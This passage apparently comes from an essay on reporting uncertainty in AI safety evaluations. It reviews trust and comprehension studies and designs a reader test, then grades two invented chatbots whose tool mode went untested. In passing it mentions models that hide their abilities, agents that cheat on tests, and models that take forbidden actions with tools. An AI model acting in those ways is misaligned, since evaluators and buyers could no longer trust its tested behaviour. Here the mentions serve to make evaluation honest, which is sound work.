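One of the false statements was that the true average had a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, and 59% of the researchers accepted it. Strictly, the 95% means that if the professor repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true average. This mistake will often do little harm to someone reading a safety evaluation. It would be much worse to think the interval accounts for tasks nobody tested, or for a model that hides its abilities, but the questionnaire didn't ask about mistakes of that kind.

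The design may also make the result look somewhat worse than it is. Someone who ticked boxes at random would accept three of the six statements on average, and the form had no "don't know" box, so the first-years' score probably reflects guessing, and some of the researchers may have been guessing too. A fairer test would mix true and false statements and include a "don't know" option.

### Ranges and verbal hedges

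Evaluators may worry that admitting uncertainty will make them less credible. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only the main figure, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed. Another also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". The rest read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

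Average trust in the number, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal hedge. The drop for the range was small enough to be chance (*d* = 0.17), but the drop for the hedge was not (*d* = 0.75). When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly (*d* = 0.15) and the hedge lowered it much more (*d* = 0.55). A range hardly changed trust in the people behind the number.

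The fifth experiment ran in a live article on the BBC News website, with 1,531 readers. Those who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone (*d* = 0.19), but they trusted it about as much.

These results favour ranges over hedges, although the comparison isn't quite fair. The range for unemployment ran about 5% either side of the main figure, but a reader could take "somewhat higher or lower" to mean 20%, and would then have good reason to trust the number less.

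In the second experiment, some readers saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but the width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. Each reader saw only one range, so they had nothing to compare it with. The ranges in an access-limited evaluation can differ by far more than a factor of two, so readers may well notice the difference, but evaluators shouldn't rely on that. Printing the sampling interval directly above the wider bounds for the untested part would let readers compare the two.

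In the third experiment, a range beside a central figure did not measurably reduce trust, but a range on its own did (*d* of about 0.35). Bounds for the untested part often have no defensible central figure. An evaluator who made one up to look more trustworthy would mislead readers, so it is better to accept the lower trust and explain why there is no single best estimate. Readers who saw only the word "estimated" added to a number thought the number was as certain as readers who saw no warning did, so the word is no substitute for a range.

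### What readers think "unlikely" means

Evaluators often express their judgement in words such as "unlikely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports, for example that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. The agencies have an official probability range for each phrase. For example, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. Participants gave the lowest and highest probability they thought the reports' writers meant, and the researchers measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one.

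People who saw only the words had an average overlap of 32%. When the official range was in brackets straight after the phrase, the overlap rose to 66%. A link to a table of definitions and a box that popped up when the reader moved the mouse over the phrase both helped much less. In a pilot, only four of the twelve people who had the pop-up box noticed it. Wintle and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with statements from climate reports, in which readers opened the linked table only one time in eight. Few visitors opened the rules behind Leapfrog's hospital grades either.

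The overlap measure is strict, so a score of 66% doesn't necessarily mean that readers misunderstood the ranges they were shown. A reader who took "very unlikely (5–20%)" to mean 10–15% would have understood the phrase but scored only 33%.

A definition in a glossary is also risky because organisations define the same phrase differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" to mean a probability below 10%. A policy adviser who has worked with climate reports could apply that definition to an AI evaluation without realising that the evaluator meant up to 20%.

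Readers tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones when these are expressed in words, according to the *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* from EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency. A danger that an evaluator calls "very unlikely" may therefore worry readers more than it should, and one called "very likely" may worry them less than it should.

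*Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* reports that intelligence analysts and non-experts both calculated more accurately with single figures than with words. In one of its experiments, however, ranges such as ".70 to .80" gave no advantage over words. If a buyer needs the combined chance of several failures, the evaluator should calculate it rather than leave the buyer to combine the ranges.

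### Labels for the quality of evidence

A label such as "low certainty" works only if readers distinguish it from the finding. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*. American adults saw a graphic that put the chance of catching or passing on Covid-19 at 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it. In the first experiment, with 949 people, the graphic described the evidence as either high or low in quality or certainty. The second, with 1,191 people, compared high-quality, low-quality and unlabelled versions.

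| Label in the second experiment | Trust in the information (1–7) | Perceived effectiveness of eye protection (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 |
| No label | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 |

Readers who saw no label trusted the information significantly more than those who saw "low quality" (*d* = 0.25), and did not differ significantly from those who saw "high quality". Schneider and colleagues conclude that people respond to unlabelled evidence as if it were good. Another explanation they offer is that people start from a neutral view and react more strongly to bad news about the evidence than to good news. The averages don't show which explanation is right, since the unlabelled group was about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high". On either explanation, people trust a weak finding more when the label is left off, much as players in the disclosure experiments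 trusted silence too much.

The last column of the table shows that people who read that the evidence was weak also thought eye protection worked less well than people who saw no label did (*d* = 0.19), although every group saw the same 16% and 5.5%. If readers of AI evaluations behave the same way, a "low certainty" label will make any finding beside it seem weaker, which is another reason to rate each claim separately.

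Weak evidence deserves less trust, so a lower trust score doesn't mean the label has failed. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* argues that telling people how sure we can be does not undermine trust in health messages and may increase it. That could be true of trust in an agency over several years, even if one low rating makes people doubt the message it appears on. Measuring either kind of trust doesn't show whether readers have understood the evidence.

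Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, measured understanding directly in two randomised trials, with 543 people in the United States and 452 in Norway in the final analysis. Everyone read a summary of a real study on whether wearing glasses prevents Covid-19. The summary described the overall uncertainty in GRADE's standard wording, in plain language or not at all, and either included or omitted a margin of error. The correct view of the benefit was "mixed but more unsure than sure".

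| Description of overall uncertainty | Correct, US: no margin of error | Correct, US: with margin | Correct, Norway: no margin of error | Correct, Norway: with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 22% | 43% | 46% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 22% | 42% | 48% |
| Plain language | 37% | 28% | 53% | 37% |

Plain language helped on its own, but most of the benefit disappeared when the summary also gave a margin of error. More people then said they were "very unsure", which overstated the uncertainty. Two accurate warnings together can therefore mislead readers who would have understood either one alone, so an evaluator who plans to print a range beside a certainty label should test them together.

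Of the people who saw the margin of error, 73% chose the wrong description of what it meant. People who didn't see it did even worse, and almost none of them chose the right description. Only about 5% of each group answered "don't know", even though that was the correct answer for those who hadn't seen a margin of error, which suggests that people usually guess when they lack the information they need.

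### From the public to officials and buyers

Most of these participants were members of the public who read about one fact and had nothing at stake. AI evaluations report many findings, and their readers include officials, buyers, journalists and the developers themselves. The effects may be much larger or smaller for these readers.

Expertise probably won't remove the problem. The psychology researchers did no better with confidence intervals than first-year students, and customers with technical staff misread the Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000. Expertise may even strengthen some effects. In Schneider and colleagues' first experiment, people who were better with numbers responded more strongly to the quality label. An official who knows what "low certainty" means in medicine might give the term a good deal of weight in an AI report, even if the evaluator meant something else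 by it.

The subject matter also differs, because unemployment has a true value that a full count could establish, and a range around it looks like ordinary caution. When the range comes from a guess about whether a model conceals its abilities, readers may trust it less, or may wrongly treat it like a range around unemployment. Unlike the participants in these experiments, developers also have a reason to quote whichever part of a report suits them.

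For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed about a dozen people who use AI documentation (technical evaluators, engineers and policy specialists) while building a tool that displays AI test results. All the policy specialists said that people in their field need clear takeaways because they have little time for technical detail. The tool's default view therefore replaces a list of missing settings with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Participants were generally positive, and one said the cards saved a huge amount of time. Reuel and colleagues have not yet run their planned systematic tests of how well people can use the cards, and a summary that saves time can still mislead readers.

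*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI system with a longer report. It collected 235 responses, from 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Developers gave the card 67 out of 100 for usability and the report 59. Some participants thought the card was too simple for complex decisions, which is also a reasonable worry about any one-line access label. A higher usability score doesn't mean that a document leads people to the right decision.

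For now, it seems safe to carry over the advice that evaluators should put the number beside the word and should not count on readers to follow a link or to treat missing information as a warning. Choosing among the four forms requires a reader test that uses AI evaluations.

### Designing the test

The evaluator starts with one list of findings about an invented model, to avoid revealing a real developer's results. They use that list to write four reports, one each with a capped grade, a wider range, not-assessed entries and an access label. Each report may omit only what its form would normally omit. All four should carry the same evaluator's name, because the experiment on sustainability reports suggested that readers respond to who did the work.

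A few people should then read the drafts aloud and say what they think each sentence means. Holst and colleagues did this with seven people, rewrote their summaries, and tested the new versions on a few more before starting the trial. This takes little effort and catches sentences that confuse nearly everyone.

In the main test, a computer assigns each reader at random to one version. A fifth group sees only a headline. The most realistic way to get that headline is to give the full report to several journalists, ask each for a headline and an opening sentence, and pick one of the headlines at random. The evaluator can also count how many journalists included the main limitation. If people who read a full report make as many mistakes as the headline group, the rest of the report isn't helping them. Comparing how well readers understand each version through news coverage would take a separate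 headline group for each.

Everyone answers the same four questions. The evaluator writes the answer key before collecting responses, to avoid being tempted to adjust it to suit a favourite format.

| Question | Correct answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that someone will use this model to shut down a hospital's computers in the next year? | Anything within a range that the evaluators agreed beforehand | A figure outside the range, with "too low" and "too high" counted separately |
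| Which of these two models is safer? | "The reports don't show" for one pair; a named model for a second pair | Naming either model in the first pair; any other answer in the second |
| Which of these eight abilities did the evaluators leave untested? | The four on the evaluators' list | Marking any untested ability as tested |
| Would you approve the model under the purchasing rule on this page? | Whatever the rule requires | Approving a model that fails the rule, or rejecting one that meets it |

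The first question names a specific event because "serious harm" could mean a data leak to one reader and thousands of deaths to another. If the evaluators can't agree on a range, the correct answer is "the report gives no basis for a figure", and every version of the questionnaire must offer that option. Answers that are too low deserve the most attention, since limited access already tends to make models look safer than they are.

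For the second question, the first pair could be a model that passed a five-day test through an interface and a model in which evaluators with two months of deep access found moderate faults. The second pair should be two models that had the same thorough testing but clearly different results, to catch readers who answer "the reports don't show" to everything. To catch similar answers to the third question, the evaluator should also record how often readers mark a tested ability as untested.

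The fourth question gives readers a rule because people can reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept. For example, the rule might allow a purchase only if someone tested the model for hacking with its safeguards off. A reader who approves the purchase when no one ran that test has misread the report, whatever their tolerance for risk. The evaluator can also ask what readers would decide without a rule, but should report those answers as preferences, not errors.

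Every question should include a "don't know" option, because the headline group can't know what was untested. "Don't know" is that group's right answer to the third question, and the share who choose something else shows how often people guess when they lack the information.

### How many readers

Suppose one form leads 40% of readers into an error and another leads 25% into it. The number of readers needed in each group is roughly

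*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For 40% and 25%, *n* is about 150. The requirement is highest when the two rates lie either side of 50%, where a 15-point difference takes about 170 readers per group. An evaluator who doesn't know the error rates in advance should plan for 170, or 850 across five groups.

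To end up with 850 readers, the evaluator should recruit about 1,130, because some will have to be excluded from the analysis. Holst and colleagues excluded about a quarter of their American participants, for reasons such as failing attention checks or finishing too quickly.

That number is enough for one comparison on one question, and the evaluator should name both in advance. Five groups make ten possible pairs, and testing them all at the usual 5% threshold would make a false alarm quite likely. A simple correction divides the threshold by ten, which raises the requirement to about 290 readers per group, or roughly 1,930 recruits in all. Holst and colleagues paid their American participants $4.30 each. At that rate, the larger test would cost about $8,300 plus the recruitment company's fees, which is much less than the cost of even a limited audit.

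Smaller groups can easily give unclear results. Each group in the trials by Holst and colleagues had between 71 and 101 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 20 points. In the United States, plain language produced a 16-point improvement with a 95% interval from about 4 to 29 points, so the true benefit could be slight or very large.

Few evaluators could recruit 850 officials or hospital buyers. With 40 in each group, the test would reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more. The evaluator could instead show each official two reports on different invented models, one in each form, and vary which form and model come first. If 35% of officials make the error with exactly one of the two forms, about 120 officials in total are enough to detect a 15-point difference. But someone who has answered "What was untested?" once will look for the gaps in the next report,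 so the evaluator should also publish separate results for the first report each official read.

A team with five days to evaluate a model has no time to test its wording on readers. It is better to do this when an organisation such as the AI Evaluator Forum writes a reporting template, because one good test could then serve many evaluations. Evaluators would need to repeat the test only when they changed the template or began writing for a different kind of reader.

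## One evaluation reported in four ways

In this invented example, an evaluator tests two chatbots, Model X and Model Y, for three weeks each. The evaluator sends each model 400 harmful requests through the public interface, with the safety filters on. Model X complies with six of them and Model Y with none.

Each model will also have a tool-using mode, in which it can send emails, search files and run code. The developers expect this mode to account for 25% of use, but it was unfinished when testing began, so neither developer offered it for testing. Real evaluations have similar gaps. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests, to help people choose between models. The index's list of risks marks malicious tool calls as "future scope".

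The evaluator grades each model on how often it would comply with harmful requests across all expected use. An A means a rate below 1%, a B from 1% to below 5%, a C from 5% to below 20%, and a D 20% or more. The table uses the Wilson interval and the bounds for untested use explained earlier.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in chat | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | 0 of 400 |
| Grade from the tests alone | B | A |
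| Grade with a ceiling of B | B | B |
| 95% sampling interval, chat only | 0.7% to 3.2% | 0% to 1% |
| All use, no assumption about the tool mode | 0.5% to 27% (A to D) | 0% to 26% (A to D) |
| All use, if the tool mode fails at most three times as often as the upper limit for chat | 0.5% to 4.8% (A to B) | 0% to 1.4% (A to B) |

These figures assume that harmful requests are split between chat and tools in the same proportions as other use, and that the 400 requests are independent. The second assumption is generous. In one set of tests on strategic games, *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) found that accounting for related trials widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1.

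Three people read the result. A hospital manager wants to buy the safer model. A regulator approves a model only if its overall failure rate is below 5%, which means a B or better. A headline writer has room for about ten words. Nobody has tested these report lines on real readers, so each prediction about how one of the three would react includes "probably", except where the 5% rule settles the regulator's decision.

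### With a ceiling on the grade

> Model X: B. Model Y: B, the highest grade available for a three-week test through an interface.

The hospital manager would probably treat the models as equally safe and choose the cheaper one. That ignores useful evidence, because if the two models were equally likely to comply in chat, all six failures would fall on the same model only about 3% of the time.

There is a case for lowering Y's grade and leaving X's alone. Taking the chat results at face value, Y would lose its A if the tool mode failed 4% of the time, while X would keep its B until the tool mode failed 15.5% of the time. But if X's tool mode failed that often, X would deserve a C, and the ceiling would still leave it at a B.

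The regulator approves both models, and would have approved both without the ceiling, since a B is enough.

Recent coverage suggests that a headline writer who saw an A and a B would probably write about the winner. When the testing company Gray Swan published results for dozens of models in December, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) added in its headline that open models had fared worst. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) opened with the cheating rates of two models, 0.8% and 62.8%, without a range for either. A range would hardly have mattered with a gap that large, but it matters a good deal when the two rates are 1.5% and zero.

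A ranking can also turn into an absolute claim. Anthropic came first of nine companies in July's AI Safety Index, and *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) began by calling it "the safest AI company in the world", although the article was critical. With the ceiling in place, the headline would probably be "Two chatbots earn a B for safety". That is duller, but it doesn't declare a winner based on a three-week test.

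### With a wider range

> Model X complied with 6 of 400 requests (1.5%). The sampling range for chat is 0.7% to 3.2%, and the range for all use, including the untested tool mode, is 0.5% to 27%. Model Y complied with 0 of 400 requests. Its sampling range for chat is 0% to 1%, and its range for all use is 0% to 26%.

The regulator can't approve either model, because both ranges go far above 5%. The hospital manager would probably compare 27% with 26%, decide that the models are about the same, and overlook the chat ranges, which favour Y. A headline writer would probably present the upper end, a worst case that nobody observed, almost as if it had been measured, as in "Chatbot may obey one in four harmful requests".

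The three-times assumption narrows X's range to between 0.5% and 4.8%, so the regulator can now approve it, though only just. If the tool mode's failure rate were 3.2 times chat's upper limit instead of three times, X's upper bound would reach 5%. The evaluator therefore needs a good reason for choosing three.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. The researchers gave 11 models harmful requests paired with images, first without tools and then with tools for tasks such as zooming in, reading text and running code. Every model refused less often when it had the tools. Failures to refuse rose by 17.7% on average, and the largest rise for any model on any of the three test sets was 68.7%. That is about 1.7 times the original rate, well within a factor of three.

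But these models often failed even without tools, with average failure rates between 14% and 66%. Multiplying works badly for a model like Y, whose failure rate is so close to zero that tripling it makes little difference. Measured in percentage points, tools raised each model's average failure rate by between 2.3 and 12.6 points. If tools added 12.6 points to the upper bound for chat, the upper bounds for all use would be 6.4% for X and 4.1% for Y, and the regulator would have to turn X down.

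The tools in Takehi and colleagues' study helped a model examine a picture, and the harm was still in its written answer. A model that can send emails may also do harm by acting. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models with tools for actions such as placing a trade, retrieving a patient's record or changing a student's grade. They sent each harmful request once in plain chat and once with the tools available, then checked whether the model had taken any of 20 forbidden actions. Under ordinary prompting, 10% to 52% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe action when it had tools.

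If Model Y behaved like that, its overall failure rate would be between 2.5% and 14%, a B or a C. It might well do better, because the five models were fairly small or old and refused only 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. One reading of the same data supports the evaluator, since none of the five took unsafe actions more than 2.2 times as often as it failed to refuse in chat. The factor of three is therefore defensible for models that fail often, but close to a guess for a model that hardly ever fails. If the evaluator prints it at all, they should label it as a judgement.

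### With an access label

> Model X complied with 6 of 400 harmful requests and Model Y with 0. The evaluators had chat-only access through the public interface for 15 working days, with filters on and no view of the chain of thought.

The evaluator has to write this out because neither proposed scale has a code for it. The test was five working days too short for AL1, the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose. It was long enough for AAL-1, the lowest assurance level from Brundage and colleagues, but that level requires access to several versions of the model.

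Both models carry the same label, so it can't help the hospital manager choose between them. The manager would probably pick Y for its zero failures, which is sensible if the hospital only wants a chatbot. But many managers who plan to let the model book appointments would probably miss the words "chat only" or fail to realise that they rule out that use.

The regulator has no overall failure rate to compare with 5% and would probably ask for one. The headline would probably be "Chatbot refuses all 400 harmful requests", which is true but leaves out the label.

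### With a not-assessed entry

> In chat, Model X gets a B and Model Y gets an A. We give neither model a grade for all expected use because we did not assess the tool-using mode, which accounts for about 25% of that use and was unfinished when testing began. Even if Model Y never failed in chat, a 4% failure rate in this mode would lower its overall grade from A to B.

The evaluator follows the auditors' approach to missing evidence, grading the narrower claim and giving no grade for the wider one. A hospital that needs only chat can use the chat grades. If a hospital also wants the tools, it can see that the report has no result for them, and its manager would probably ask when they will be tested.

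The regulator can't approve either model for all use, since neither has an overall grade. A European regulator would probably regard the gap as serious. Signatories to the EU's code of practice, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, recognise that risk assessment should cover, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, other software into which a model may be integrated, and that precaution is important where the data do not allow a complete assessment. These general principles do not ban releasing a model with an untested mode, so a regulator might accept a promise to test that mode before launch.

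A headline writer would probably shorten "A for chat" to "A", but anyone who reads past the headline can still see from the entry what is missing. This is much harder to work out from a count, such as the one on the front page of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The page lists 16 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, with three percentages for each. Readers have to open the individual reports to find out which tests Neon lacks.

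### A combined version

For Model Y, the four pieces of information could fit into a short report:

> Model Y refused all 400 harmful requests we sent in chat, so we grade it A for chat. We give no grade for all expected use because we could not test its tool-using mode, which makes up about a quarter of that use and was unfinished when testing began. We estimate a failure rate of 0% to 1% for chat, allowing only for sampling error, and 0% to 26% for all expected use, assuming nothing about the untested mode. The overall rate would stay below 5% if the tool-using mode failed less than about 17% of the time. We tested through the public interface from 2 to 20 March (15 working days), with filters on and no access to the chain of thought.

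The report for Model X would open with "Model X refused 394 of the 400 harmful requests we sent in chat" and give a B for chat. Its ranges would be 0.7% to 3.2% and 0.5% to 27%, and its last figure would be about 10% instead of 17%.

That last figure replaces the three-times assumption. The evaluator takes the upper limit for chat and calculates how badly the tool mode would have to do for the overall rate to reach 5%. The evaluator doesn't have to guess how the tool mode behaves, and readers can compare the answer with whatever evidence they trust. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that even their best model took unsafe actions on about 10% of the requests it had refused in chat, which is roughly the rate at which X would lose its B.

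The hospital manager would probably choose Y for chat and put off any decision about tools. The regulator can't approve either model for all uses, but knows what a further test would have to show and could approve chat alone if the law allows it. The headline would probably still be about the 400 refusals. However, a journalist who copies the opening sentence into the story would also report the gap, which wouldn't happen with the versions that mention it further down.

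The combined version may contain too much, with two ranges, a label and a blank. In the trials by Holst and colleagues, a plain description of uncertainty worked less well once a margin of error appeared beside it. If a reader test showed the same problem here, the sampling range could be the first item to move to an appendix, since it accounts for about one percentage point of Y's uncertainty and the untested mode accounts for 25.

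### If the evaluator gains the missing mode

Suppose the developers finish the tool mode and the evaluator sends another 400 harmful requests to each model through it. X complies with 12 (3%) and Y with 40 (10%). Weighting chat at 75% and tools at 25% gives

X: (75% × 1.5%) + (25% × 3%) = 1.9%

Y: (75% × 0%) + (25% × 10%) = 2.5%.

A standard method of combining the two sampling intervals gives about 1.2% to 3.3% for X and 1.9% to 3.6% for Y. Both models now earn a B without a ceiling, and the regulator can approve both without assuming anything about the tool mode. The ranges overlap too much to show which model is safer overall, but the hospital manager no longer needs to know that, because Y is the better choice for chat and X for tools. The report should therefore print the two results separately as well as the overall grade.

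A reversal like this is plausible. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat and Command R 7B refused 67%. With tools, however, Qwen took unsafe actions on 54% of the requests and Command R on only 11%. Command R's rate was lower partly because it rarely used its tools, and every time it did use one on a harmful request, the action was unsafe.

The evaluator could have learned something useful from fewer than 400 extra requests. If Y had refused the first 50 in the tool mode, its upper bound for all use would have fallen from 26% to below 3%. By contrast, another 4,000 refusals in chat would have left the bound above 25%.

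### If the developer refuses to provide it

Now suppose that Y's tool mode was finished all along and the developer would not let the evaluator test it. The chat grade and both ranges stay the same, because the evaluator has seen exactly the same behaviour. Only the reason in the not-assessed entry changes:

> We did not assess the tool-using mode. We asked for access to it on 16 February, but the developer declined on 23 February, citing commercial secrecy, and offered no alternative.

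Under the ceiling, Y gets a B whether its developer refused or hadn't finished, so there is no extra penalty for refusing. A scheme that scored the developer's refusal as the worst possible result would count the tool mode as failing every time, which would put Y's overall rate at 25% and its grade at D. Y would then rank below X, even though the evaluator saw X, but not Y, comply with a harmful request.

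Because the refusal is on its own line, the hospital manager can ask the developer about it before signing anything. The disclosure experiments suggest that many managers probably wouldn't be suspicious enough to ask. The regulator still can't approve Y for all use, and would probably be less willing to accept a promise of later testing from a company that had already refused. The headline writer would probably leave out the 400 refusals and write "AI company blocks safety test of new tools". Unlike the earlier headlines, this one would include the evaluation's main limitation, though readers might take it as proof that the tools are dangerous.
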